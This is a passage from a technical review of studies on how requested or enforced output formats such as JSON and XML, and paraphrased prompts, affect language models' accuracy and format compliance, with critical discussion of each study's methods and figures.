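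### Prompt or decoder?

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from that of constrained decoding by keeping the prompt fixed and switching constrained decoding on and off. The prompt for this comparison contained the grammar and two worked examples. Six open-weight models, three reasoning tests and four formats gave 72 combinations, and 39 of them differed significantly from the free-form answers in at least one condition. In 36 of the 39, the effect appeared with the request alone. Constrained decoding was involved in 15, including 3 where the effect appeared only after it was switched on. The request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by a further 1.6.

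Syntax errors do not explain the loss either. If they did, fixing them should have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but constrained decoding made far more outputs valid without raising accuracy (see the compliance figures given earlier).

The count of 36 against 3 exaggerates the contrast somewhat, since a 1.6-point effect is much less likely than a 3.9-point effect to reach significance. The averages also hide large effects in both directions. On MATH-500 in JSON, the request lowered the six models' accuracy by an average of 6.6 points, and masking lowered it by another 4.3. For smollm3-3b, masking increased the loss from 11.9 points to 22.8. But when nemotron3-nano was shown XML only through worked examples, masking reduced its loss on the same test from 44.9 points to 1.9. Lee and colleagues could not test the decoder on its own, because models forced into a format without being told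 about it wrote incoherent text.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion from a smaller experiment. Three models answered 200 of the GSM8K school mathematics problems in five runs each, with hidden reasoning switched off:

| Model | Free form | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
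| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON slightly raised accuracy for two of the models, while enforcing it lowered Llama's by 25.3 points. Verma concludes that the decoder is responsible for the format tax. That conclusion relies heavily on one model, and the problems were easy. In Fan's experiment, discussed below, a JSON request also caused no significant loss on GSM8K, even for models that lost a great deal of accuracy on harder problems.

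The limit derived above implies that, if Verma changed only the decoder, at least a quarter of Llama's answers to the JSON request must have broken the grammar that the decoder later enforced. So Llama may have kept its accuracy under the request partly by not following the requested format, for example by working through the problem before opening the JSON object.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) shows this pattern more directly in three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Enforcing a schema that held only the answer raised valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. On two-step arithmetic problems, when Ray asked for JSON without enforcing it, the models scored 32.2% under lenient scoring, which counts correct answers even if the receiving program would reject the output. They scored 3.3% under strict scoring, which counts only correct answers the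 program would accept. With enforcement, both scores were 5.3%, so a developer who discards outputs that fail to parse would have seen a small improvement. One model, SmolLM2-1.7B, became more accurate with enforcement even under lenient scoring.

In another of Ray's experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Its accuracy was 91.5% when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema, although every output was valid in both conditions. Masking cannot have caused this 43.5-point drop, because there were no invalid outputs to remove. Either the decoder enforced something stricter than the validity check, such as a particular field order or spacing, or the two runs differed in some other way.

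A stricter grammar can affect accuracy even if the restriction looks trivial. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) examines constraints whose units don't line up with the model's tokens, a mismatch that can lower accuracy significantly. For example, a model may usually write a quotation mark and the letters after it as one token, and a decoder that requires a separate quotation mark forces it into a sequence it has rarely seen. Enforcement should be harmless when the model already follows the format. Verma found this on a function-calling test, where Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time and enforcing the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 points.

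Constraints can also help by ruling out wrong answers. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), constraints that suited the target program helped a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model more than a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. So Ray's results don't mean that enforcement always lowers small models' accuracy.

### Shorter reasoning

If the request for a format causes most of the loss in accuracy, it may do so by making the model reason less. Lee and colleagues compared the lengths of free-form and formatted answers to the same questions, using about 110,000 pairs. The formatted answer was shorter in 71% of pairs, and the median difference over all pairs was 162 tokens. They then sorted the pairs by the difference in length and calculated how often a correct free-form answer became wrong when formatted. This flip rate was lowest where the lengths nearly matched and rose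 above 40% where the formatted answer was much shorter or much longer. The U-shape appeared in all six models and was nearly the same with and without constrained decoding, which again suggests that the request is the main cause.

The U-shape is weaker evidence about the cause than it looks. Shortening can't explain why much longer answers also flipped more often. Answers to difficult questions probably vary more from run to run in both length and correctness, so two free-form runs might also show a U-shape. Lee and colleagues had no second free-form run to compare.

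Better evidence comes from deliberately varying how much the format lets a model reason. Fan asked GPT-4o for a JSON object containing only the answer, and its accuracy on the hardest MATH problems fell from 56.3% to 17.0%. With one reasoning field added, it scored 58.7%. The other three models lost little or nothing with the answer-only schema, perhaps because they reasoned outside the object despite the instruction. There is also a theoretical reason to expect a loss. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model whose grammar allows only finitely many outputs and no reasoning can solve only problems that a fixed-depth circuit can solve. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit.

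But length can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. GPT-4o-mini averaged 752 tokens in free form and 852 with Fan's longest JSON schema, yet its accuracy fell from 60% to 34%.

### Competition for capacity

Fan proposes that keeping track of brackets, field names and quotation marks uses some of the limited capacity that a model needs for the problem. On this view, a strong model has enough capacity for both, while a weaker one working near its limit makes mistakes.

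A JSON prompt with many fields is also longer and asks for more than "think step by step", which could lower accuracy by itself. To separate the two, Fan wrote a prose prompt that asked for the same content as the JSON schema, including a restatement of the problem, the known values and a check of each step, but let the model answer in ordinary text. Accuracy on 100 hard MATH problems, averaged over three runs, was:

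| Model | Short free-form prompt | Detailed prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Sonnet was unaffected. The other two models lost 8 to 9 points when asked for the extra content in prose, and another 19 to 28 when they had to put it in JSON. Most of the loss therefore came from the JSON requirement, which rules out the content of the instructions as the main cause.

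For Haiku, however, much of the remaining gap came from the 2,048-token limit described earlier. With 8,192 tokens it scored 84.0% in JSON, higher than its score in prose under the smaller limit. That part of the gap is therefore weak evidence of competition inside the model. Verma's first run had a similar problem in the free-form condition, where Verma had left hidden reasoning on. The reasoning used up the token limit before Qwen3-8B reached an answer, so the model scored 27.2% on a test where it normally scores about 92%. Verma recognised the figure as impossible and repeated the run with hidden reasoning off.

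The evidence for competition therefore comes mostly from GPT-4o-mini. None of its responses reached the limit, and the larger limit raised its JSON accuracy only from 34% to 36%. Its accuracy also fell steadily as the schema grew, from 58.3% with one reasoning field to 47.1% with structured steps and 36.3% with the full schema. The number of fields, the depth of nesting and the prompt length all increased together, so it isn't possible to tell which of these lowered accuracy.

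Fan also classified 81 problems that three models solved in free form but got wrong with the full schema. Haiku mostly left out steps (20 of 35), while GPT-4o mostly made arithmetic mistakes (12 of 21). Fan interprets the arithmetic mistakes as a sign of divided attention, but they could also occur because the model had seen little mathematics written inside JSON.

### Training on JSON alone

Familiarity with a format probably matters for gpt-5.4-nano. Its MATH-500 accuracy fell by 59.4 points under constrained XML and by 28.7 points under constrained LaTeX, but did not fall like this under constrained JSON. When Lee and colleagues requested XML without enforcing it, accuracy fell by only 2.7 points, so the decoder caused the rest of the XML drop. Under the XML constraint, the model's answers shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90 because it skipped the calculation.

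Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training in structured output was mainly in JSON. This fits the pattern well, but they can't confirm it without access to the training data.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If a model loses accuracy because it has to reason and format at the same time, separating the two tasks should restore it. Lee and colleagues tried two ways of separating them. In two-pass generation, the first call answers the question with no mention of a format, and a second call rewrites the answer in the required notation. With hidden reasoning, the model sees the format request from the start but works in a private scratchpad before it writes the formatted answer.

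| Compared with one formatted call | Two-pass generation | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 42 of 72 | 43 of 72 |
| Significantly worse | 2 of 72 | 11 of 72 |
| Average change | +6.8 points | +9.2 points |

Two-pass generation worked even with constrained decoding in the second call, so masking does little harm once the answer exists. But two-pass scores averaged about 2 points above free-form scores, which a second call that only rewrote the answer could not have achieved. The formats include a reasoning section, so the second call probably solved some problems again. In one extreme case, olmo3-7b scored 22.4 points above its free-form result on the GPQA science questions. Without a control in which the second call rewrites the answer in ordinary prose, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from separating solving from formatting and how much from a second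 attempt.

Hidden reasoning also improves free-form answers, so its 9.2-point gain is not evidence about the effect of format. Comparing the two conditions with a scratchpad in both is more informative. On MATH-500, formatted answers averaged 5 to 10 points below free-form ones without hidden reasoning, depending on the model, but no model lost more than 3 points when both conditions had it. The scratchpads also differed little between formats. Their lengths for free-form and formatted answers to the same question were strongly correlated (0.72), and at most 3% of their sentences mentioned formatting.

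Of the 11 cases that hidden reasoning made worse, 8 were ZebraLogic puzzles. Hidden reasoning can lower accuracy on these puzzles even without a format request, as it did for olmo3-7b, whose free-form accuracy fell from 69.3% to 51.7%, so these cases don't count against the explanation. For essays in LaTeX, hidden reasoning didn't help, but two-pass generation recovered part of the lost quality. That makes sense if the problem is composing and formatting at the same time, because the model can plan an essay in hidden reasoning but still has to write the prose and markup together.

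Fan also tested separation, using a single prompt that told the model to think first and then convert its solution to JSON. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%. But the JSON in this prompt was much simpler than the full schema it was compared with. When the models answered directly in the schema with one reasoning field, Haiku scored 90.3% and GPT-4o-mini 58.3%. Shortening the schema therefore raised accuracy at least as much as delaying the JSON did, so this experiment adds little evidence for separation.

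### Where the explanations conflict

Lee and colleagues, Ray and Fan all advise letting a model reason before it has to format, and their results mostly support this. Studies disagree about whether the prompt or the decoder lowers accuracy, partly because models differ in whether they follow format requests. A model that follows a JSON request loses accuracy as soon as the prompt asks for JSON, whereas a model that ignores the request loses accuracy only when a decoder enforces it. In an experiment on the second kind of model, the decoder will seem to be the cause even if both models lose accuracy because the format leaves no room to reason. The gpt-5.4-nano collapse doesn't fit this explanation, because its XML schema had a reasoning field.

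Limited capacity and unfamiliarity with the format each explain a result that the other does not. On the same MATH-500 problems, with the format enforced in both cases, gpt-5.4-nano did well in JSON and very badly in XML, which unfamiliarity with XML would explain. GPT-4o-mini lost 4 points with the long JSON schema on easy problems and 28 on hard ones, which limited capacity would explain. Both causes are probably real, but in different models.

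Researchers disagree about whether asking for a format still lowers the accuracy of the strongest models. Lee and colleagues take the results of recent closed models as evidence that the format tax can be eliminated, while Fan argues that the tests were too easy for those models and that the loss would return on harder ones. Fan's evidence is that Claude Opus 4.7 lost about 5 points in JSON on the AIME competition problems and 4.0 points on GPQA. Neither drop is statistically significant alone, though the two combined are (p = 0.024). However, Fan chose to combine them after seeing the results, and adding a third, much harder test, on which JSON made no difference, raises the p-value to 0.17. The AIME result also fits poorly with Fan's theory that structured output is safe when a model scores above 90% without it. Opus scored 96.2% in free form, so under that theory it should have had enough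 spare capacity to handle JSON without losing accuracy.

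## Does a paraphrase change the answer or its format?

Rewording a request can make a model give a different answer, or give the same answer in a form that a program can't read. Most studies measure only the first effect, because they keep the answer format fixed and score whatever they can extract. They mostly find that rewording lowers average accuracy by a few points but changes many more individual answers than the drop in accuracy suggests. One study that checked the format separately found much larger effects on format, though only in some small models.

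### Accuracy when the format stays the same

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tested two 7-billion-parameter models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Each model answered about 300 easy and 300 hard questions, first in the original wording and then as reworded by the other model. The answer options stayed the same, and the prompt asked for a JSON object with the letter of the chosen option and a short explanation.

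| Model | Questions | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | Hard | 75% | 69% |

The study reports no significance test, but the first three drops are large enough to pass McNemar's test even in the worst case, where the errors before and after rewording fall on entirely different questions. The first drop only just passes, and the figures are rounded. Mistral's result on the hard questions could be chance if many answers changed from right to wrong and many others from wrong to right. Navarro Carranza also suspects that the rigid answer format caused some of the errors. Both wordings used the same format, so it could contribute to the drops only if rewording made it harder to follow, which the study did not measure.

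*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, in which GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. The researchers gave all six wordings to 34 models and asked for only the number of an option. They took the most probable token as the answer, which left very little room for formatting errors. On average, a model gave different answers to different wordings of the same question for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Letting the models reason first made their answers about 7% less consistent.

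On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher with the original wording than with random mixtures of the six wordings. This count is a poor measure of how far scores dropped, because an average over thousands of questions barely varies between mixtures, which makes even a small loss noticeable. The models' rankings hardly changed, correlating above 0.9 with the original rankings on every benchmark.

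Consistency alone is a poor sign of quality. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, Lunardi and colleagues found that the more consistent ones were less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), and they could not fully explain why. One possible explanation is that the weakest models choose the same option number for every question, which would make them perfectly consistent under paraphrase. In the paper's accuracy table, the six weakest models have almost identical scores on all six benchmarks, each close to 25%, as they would if they all chose the same number. Among larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (a correlation of 0.79).

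Multiple-choice tests limit how much an answer can change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, answer factual and mathematical questions in free form, without random sampling. GPT-4.1's average accuracy across all wordings was lower than its accuracy on the original wording by 0.9 points on SimpleQA (a test of obscure facts), 2.6 on TruthfulQA (which targets common misconceptions), 4.3 on GSM8K and 3.9 on MATH-500.

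Individual grades changed much more than overall accuracy did. The researchers graded each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, then compared the grade for the original wording with the most common grade across all wordings. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, using the most common grade raised accuracy by 0.5 points, but the two grades differed for 16.5% of the questions. On SimpleQA they differed for 21.8%, but some of those changes didn't affect whether the answer was correct. Only 9.1% of the questions were graded correct on the original wording and 6.8% by the most common grade, so at most 15.9% can have gained or lost a correct answer. The other changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.

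Results for newer models are sparse. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten pairs of reworded moral dilemmas. Each model gave the same verdict on both versions in nine or ten pairs, but with so few pairs the true rate of agreement could be about 20 percentage points lower. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 prompts about what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left in the rain. Rewording did not reliably change how often the four models tested chose the living subject, though individual choices may still have flipped.

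In Brittlebench, a 2026 benchmark by Romanou and colleagues, changes to the prompt that kept its meaning lowered the accuracy of frontier models by up to 12%, according to *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026). Such changes include more than paraphrase, so the figure doesn't show the effect of rewording alone.

### Errors that come from scoring

The usual objection to these results is that the test may be at fault. Many multiple-choice benchmarks do not require the model to write an answer. The scorer calculates how probable the model finds the text of each option *a* after the question *q*, and takes the most probable option as the answer:

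$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \log P(a_i \mid q).$$

When a benchmark scores a model by the probability it gives each option's text, the result depends on how the benchmark's author worded the options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 in the author's wording and 0.09 in another wording, and gives a wrong option 0.03 in the author's wording and 0.04 in another. The scorer marks the model wrong because 0.02 is less than 0.03, although the correct option has the higher probability when each option is given its most probable wording.

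Janeiro and colleagues trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so that both learned from the same facts. On the easy ARC questions in multiple-choice format, the smallest English model scored 71.6% and the Spanish one 66.3%. When the two models had to write their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%, so the gap in the multiple-choice scores probably came from wording.

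Their remedy, ParaEval, has another model write five paraphrases of every option and keeps the highest score for each:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \, \max_j \log P(a_i^{(j)} \mid q).$$

This shrank the gaps between models with the same knowledge by 14% to 96%, and wording had similar effects in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters. In another experiment, the researchers reworded only the correct option and kept its highest-scoring version, which raised the smallest model's accuracy by about 8 points. Part of that gain is automatic, because the correct option had several chances at a high score and each wrong option had only one.

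ParaEval keeps the best wording, so it tests whether a model can identify an answer in at least one wording. The studies above test robustness, which is whether the answer stays the same across all wordings. The scoring fault also can't explain the drops found by Navarro Carranza and by Lunardi and colleagues, because they reworded only the questions, not the options, and their models answered with a letter or number.

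### Paraphrases that change the meaning

Bad paraphrases are a more serious problem. For *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025), human annotators checked 4,452 paraphrases of short scenes from BBQ, a test of social bias. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the paraphrases as part of AUGMENT, a method that asks for one specific kind of rewording at a time. A valid paraphrase had to follow that instruction, sound natural and keep the meaning. The last two columns below give the share of invalid paraphrases multiplied by the share of errors that the annotators attributed to a change in meaning.

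| Rewording | Valid, GPT-4o | Valid, DeepSeek | Meaning changed, GPT-4o | Meaning changed, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More formal style | 92% | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| Different prepositions | 82% | 65% | 2% | 2% |
| Synonyms | 77% | 62% | 9% | 20% |
| African American English | 72% | 76% | 0% | 1% |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 33% | 39% | 21% | 11% |

Most invalid paraphrases broke the instruction or sounded odd, and would not necessarily lead a model to the wrong answer. But even small edits sometimes changed the facts. One paraphrase replaced a candidate "for a software company" with a candidate "from" it, and another replaced "missed" with "avoided" in describing two people who had missed a lot of work. The synonym figures are the least certain because the annotators often disagreed about synonym paraphrases. The automatic filter also accepted many invalid paraphrases. The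 annotators had judged only 43% of the changes between active and passive that it accepted to be valid.

These error rates cast doubt on part of the ARC result. Navarro Carranza used 7-billion-parameter models to paraphrase the questions, and the automatic checks confirmed only that each rewording was present, different from the original and long enough. Manual inspection found some that added or left out information. If a tenth of the rewordings changed the question and half of those turned a correct answer into a wrong one, accuracy would fall by four or five points, which is most of the loss in three of the four comparisons.

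Lunardi and colleagues argue that their paraphrases are sound because the number of different answers rose with each wording they added. But that number cannot fall as wordings are added, and bad paraphrases would raise it too. Their instructions also told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment, which could spoil questions from HellaSwag, a benchmark where the model chooses how an unfinished passage continues.

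Faghih and colleagues filtered their paraphrases more carefully, keeping one only if one model judged that it asked for the same information and another found that each version implied the other. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed that the two versions matched in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. The remaining mismatches could still explain some of the loss on GSM8K, where all 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on average. If 5% of the paraphrases had altered the problem, a model that normally solves 94% would lose up to 4.7 points, and GPT-4.1 lost 4.3. Its loss nearly disappeared under majority voting, which could mean either that a few bad paraphrases were outvoted or that the model made occasional mistakes on sound ones. The researchers report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

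Average accuracy changed little when Chataigner and colleagues gave their filtered paraphrases to nine models. For each model, they compared five kinds of rewording with the original, making 45 comparisons per benchmark. On MMLU, only 2 were significant, about as many as chance would produce. This result probably understates the effect, because they kept the original sentence wherever no paraphrase passed the filters, and because six of the nine models scored close to random guessing even with the original wording. On BBQ, 16 comparisons were significant, including all five for Gemma 3 12B, the most accurate model. Its overall accuracy still fell only from 82.5% to 82.0%.

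A sound paraphrase therefore probably lowers average accuracy by less than the 6 to 10 points reported for ARC, and sometimes has no measurable effect on it. Individual answers may still change, because those that go from right to wrong can be offset in the average by others that go from wrong to right.

### Labels that survive while the JSON breaks

None of these studies measured how rewording affects the format itself. Maiti and Chowdhury did, with an easy task and strict requirements for the output. Eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters sorted 4,000 short news items into four categories: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Each model had to return a JSON object with exactly three fields:

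- `label`, the category.
- `rationale_span`, a passage of 5 to 10 words copied from the news item in support of the label.
- `trigger_terms`, a list of three different phrases of 1 to 4 words, also copied from the item.

The researchers wrote one base prompt and three paraphrases, and ran each prompt three times at a temperature of 0.2. They did not use constrained decoding or repair any output. The table gives the share of outputs from which a program could extract a JSON object, and how often each model's label under a paraphrase matched its label under the base prompt. They also searched outputs with broken JSON for labels.

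| Model | JSON, base prompt | JSON, paraphrase 1 | JSON, paraphrase 2 | JSON, paraphrase 3 | Same label as base prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% | 94–95% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% | 83–94% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% | 91–93% |
| Falcon3-7B | 96.8% | 95.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% | 95–96% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 98.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 90–96% |
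| Granite-3.3-8B | 97.3% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 84.7% | 91–95% |
| LFM2-8B | 97.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.1% | 93–94% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38.2% | 28.9% | 88.6% | 14.1% | 20–35% |

With paraphrase 1, Qwen gave the same label as with the base prompt for 94.1% of the items, but fewer than a third of its outputs were JSON that a program could read. Chance can't explain the drop in readable outputs, because Qwen produced readable JSON in all three runs of the base prompt for 98.4% of the items. Mistral's JSON was about equally reliable with every wording.

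Paraphrase 1 changed 9.9% of Hermes's labels, while at most 2.8% differed between any two runs of the base prompt. Hermes's JSON stayed readable in nearly every case, so rewording changed its answers more than its format. Maiti and Chowdhury do not report how many labels were correct, so these figures measure only agreement.

Olmo's apparent instability in its answers may be mostly due to missing labels, although the paper describes both its answers and its format as unstable. When the researchers repeated the base prompt, Olmo produced JSON in all three runs for only 34.7% of the items and the same label in all three for 34.0%. If the second group falls almost entirely within the first, as seems likely, Olmo nearly always gave the same label when all three runs produced JSON. Its label agreement of 35.4% under paraphrase 3 is about as high as it could be, given how many of the base prompt's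 outputs were unusable.

Some paraphrases greatly reduced the share of outputs that met all the requirements. Qwen's share fell from half with the base prompt to 0.7% with paraphrase 1. LFM2's fell from 26% to 9% with paraphrase 3, even though it kept producing readable JSON.

### The wording that broke the JSON

Maiti and Chowdhury print one example of a failure, in which Qwen classified an article about golf. With the base prompt, the last field was a proper list:

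```
"trigger_terms": ["Ryder Cup", "America's worst days", "team competition"]
```

With paraphrase 1, the square brackets were missing:

```
"trigger_terms": "Ryder Cup", "US", "golf"
```

After the first comma, JSON requires another field name followed by a colon. The output has `"US"` and another comma there, so a parser rejects the whole object. The label, "Sports", was correct both times. The base output also breaks one of the rules, because its supporting passage, "Riley proves he belongs", has only four words.

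The missing brackets suggest a cause, which becomes clearer when the prompts are set side by side:

| Prompt | Request for JSON | Rule for `trigger_terms` | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | "Return only a valid JSON object" | "must be a list of exactly three items" | 98.6% | 94.7% |
| Paraphrase 1 | "Output only JSON" | "must contain exactly three distinct substrings" | 31.2% | 14.8% |
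| Paraphrase 2 | "A single valid JSON object" | "must be a list of three distinct copied substrings" | 97.9% | 27.8% |
| Paraphrase 3 | "The output is only JSON" | "must contain three distinct substrings" | 30.9% | 96.0% |

Qwen produced broken JSON on both prompts that leave out the word "list" and on no others. Those prompts don't specify how to store three phrases in one field, so they omit part of the format. By the definition used so far, they are not true paraphrases, and Qwen's failures are weaker evidence of sensitivity to wording than they seem. The same two prompts also use "JSON" where the others use "valid JSON object", so the missing word may not be the only cause. Adding "list" to paraphrase 1 and changing nothing else would show whether the missing word caused the failure there.

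Llama's results don't fit this explanation. It kept to the JSON format under paraphrase 3, which lacks the word, but largely failed to under paraphrase 2, which includes it. Paraphrase 2 keeps all the requirements of the base prompt, and Llama's labels under the two prompts agreed for 91.9% of the items. This is the study's best evidence that a faithful rewording can break the format while leaving most answers unchanged. However, paraphrase 2 changed the prompt's headings as well as its wording.

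### How far the result extends

Sorting news into four categories is easy, so rewording the prompt was unlikely to change the labels. On a harder task, rewording might affect the answers as much as the format. The study also tested only small models and no closed ones.

Three paraphrases are too few to establish that a model is robust. If each wording had a one-in-three chance of breaking a model's JSON, the JSON would still be intact for all three about 30% of the time. Mistral's steady results are encouraging, but a fourth wording might have broken its JSON too.

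The 150-token limit may have cut some outputs off before the JSON object closed, as a token limit did in Fan's experiment. Maiti and Chowdhury do not report how many outputs reached the limit, so it isn't clear how many failures resemble the printed example.

The experiment's set-up may also have affected the format. All the prompts asked for JSON and nothing else, but no model returned only JSON in more than 16% of its outputs under any wording. With the base prompt, six models from six developers did so in between 12.9% and 15.2% of cases. Unrelated models are unlikely to have such similar rates on their own, so the way the experiment ran the models or collected the text may have added something to the outputs. This doesn't undermine the comparison between prompts, but it makes the strictest measure hard to interpret.

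The paper's figures for "execution agreement" are not usable because they don't fit its definition of the term, which is the share of items for which both prompts produced an output that met every requirement. For Qwen, the figure for the base prompt and paraphrase 1 is 16.4%, but only 0.7% of the outputs under paraphrase 1 met every requirement, so the agreement could be at most 0.7%. The published figures may also count pairs in which both outputs failed.

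### Bare labels that turn into prose

Rewording a prompt can disturb even output formats simpler than JSON. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, studied prompts that ask for a bare label or the letter of an option. Their benchmark, PARACONSIST, contains 150 queries and five paraphrases of each. Some paraphrases change the vocabulary or sentence structure, and others expand on the meaning. Liu and Meng gave these prompts to five small models from 2025 at temperature 0.

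Many of the rewritten prompts led the models to reply in conversational prose. Only about 22% of the responses to these prompts contained the correct label anywhere as a whole word. Liu and Meng report that the other 78% fell entirely outside the set of permitted answers. Some of those may still have been right, since a reply such as "This article is about golf" implies the label "Sports" but fails the test because it doesn't contain that word.

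The two percentages add up to 100, with no separate share for responses that give a permitted but wrong label. Small models surely gave some of these responses, so the 78% probably includes them as well as format errors.

This is an effect of paraphrase only if the rewritten prompts still asked for a bare label. Liu and Meng say the prompts preserve the content of the request, which may not include the format instruction. They ask whether models still answer in the format "the original task asked for", but that wording would fit even if some rewritten prompts no longer asked for it. If some had dropped the instruction, prose would be a reasonable reply.

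This is more plausible given their finding that task type predicted the collapse better than the choice of model did. If a rewritten prompt no longer asks for a label, most models will answer in prose, so differences between models will matter little. By contrast, in Maiti and Chowdhury's experiment, where every prompt still asked for JSON, the same rewording ruined one model's output and left another's intact. Unless the PARACONSIST prompts kept their format instructions, the 78% is better read as a warning about careless rewriting than as a measure of how badly models handle paraphrase.

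## Is robustness to format changes separate from robustness to paraphrase?

Robustness to paraphrase seems at least partly separate from robustness to changes in input layout. It is less clear whether it is also separate from robustness to changes in output format, because few researchers have varied both wording and output format in the same models, and their main comparisons change only one at a time.

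If the two were a single ability, a developer could test a model on reworded prompts and assume that it would cope equally well with a request for JSON. Four findings would count against that assumption:

1. Some models fail only when the format changes, and others only when the wording changes.
2. Across models, the size of one loss is a poor guide to the size of the other.
3. When the format and the wording change together, the two losses simply add up.
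4. Training a model to withstand one change does not help it withstand the other.

### What the studies changed

Researchers use the word "format" for several different things. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, varied the output format, asking for answers as JSON, XML, YAML, CSV or a Python list, or leaving the format open. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and three sizes of Llama 2 on 11 tasks, such as sarcasm detection and reading comprehension. They also made small changes to the prompt. Most only added something, such as a greeting or the promise of a tip, but one was a paraphrase that turned a question like "Which label is best?" into the command "Select the best label."

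In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) wrote 20 versions of each question with different input layouts, 20 paraphrases and 20 versions with spelling errors. The *DOVE* dataset (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) also varies layout and wording, including the separators in the prompt and the symbols that number the answer options. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) varied only the layout.

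*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) changes the format of the data an agent reads while it works, such as the order of JSON fields or the way a date is written. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses "format" to mean the type of question, such as multiple choice or true/false. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) uses prompts that differ in wording, structure and the order of the options all at once.

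| Study | What "format" means | Does the wording vary too? | Do both change together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas and Morstatter | Output format | Yes, one rewording | Not in the main results |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | Input layout | Yes, 20 paraphrases | No |
| Habba and colleagues | Input layout | Yes | Yes |
| Seleznyov and colleagues | Input layout | No | No |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Data the agent reads | Yes | No |
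| Liu and colleagues | Question type | Yes, three wordings | Yes |
| Sadrieh and Štefánik | Structure and option order | Yes | Yes, but inseparably |

Only the first of these studies concerns output format, so most of the evidence below bears on it indirectly.

### Do some models fail only one kind of change?

If a model handles paraphrase well but fails when asked for JSON, that is weak evidence that the two kinds of robustness are separate, since JSON may just be harder. The evidence is much stronger if a second model shows the opposite pattern, because then neither change is harder for both models. Psychologists call this a double dissociation. It shows that a model can be robust to one change without being robust to the other, but not that the two kinds of robustness depend on different mechanisms inside the model. The pattern might also disappear with different formats or paraphrases.

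Chatterjee and colleagues found such a reversal for input layout. Their index, POSIX, measures how much a change of prompt alters the probability of the model's own answer. Take two versions of a prompt, *x<sub>i</sub>* and *x<sub>j</sub>*, and let *y<sub>j</sub>* be the model's answer to *x<sub>j</sub>*, with a length of *L<sub>j</sub>* tokens. The change for that pair is

$$d_{ij} = \frac{\left|\log P(y_j\mid x_j) - \log P(y_j\mid x_i)\right|}{L_j},$$

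and the score for a request is the average of these changes over all pairs of different versions, taken in both directions.

If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 under the prompt that produced it and 0.4 under a reworded prompt, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A model that ignored the change completely would score 0. These are the averages for eight models on 5,000 open-ended requests from Alpaca, a set of instructions for language models:

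| Model | Layout changes | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 0.202 | 0.252 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.164 | 0.660 |
| Llama-3-8b | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Llama-3-8b-chat | 0.150 | 0.413 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.217 | 0.242 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.296 |
| OLMo-7B-Base | 0.369 | 0.281 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 0.192 | 0.633 |

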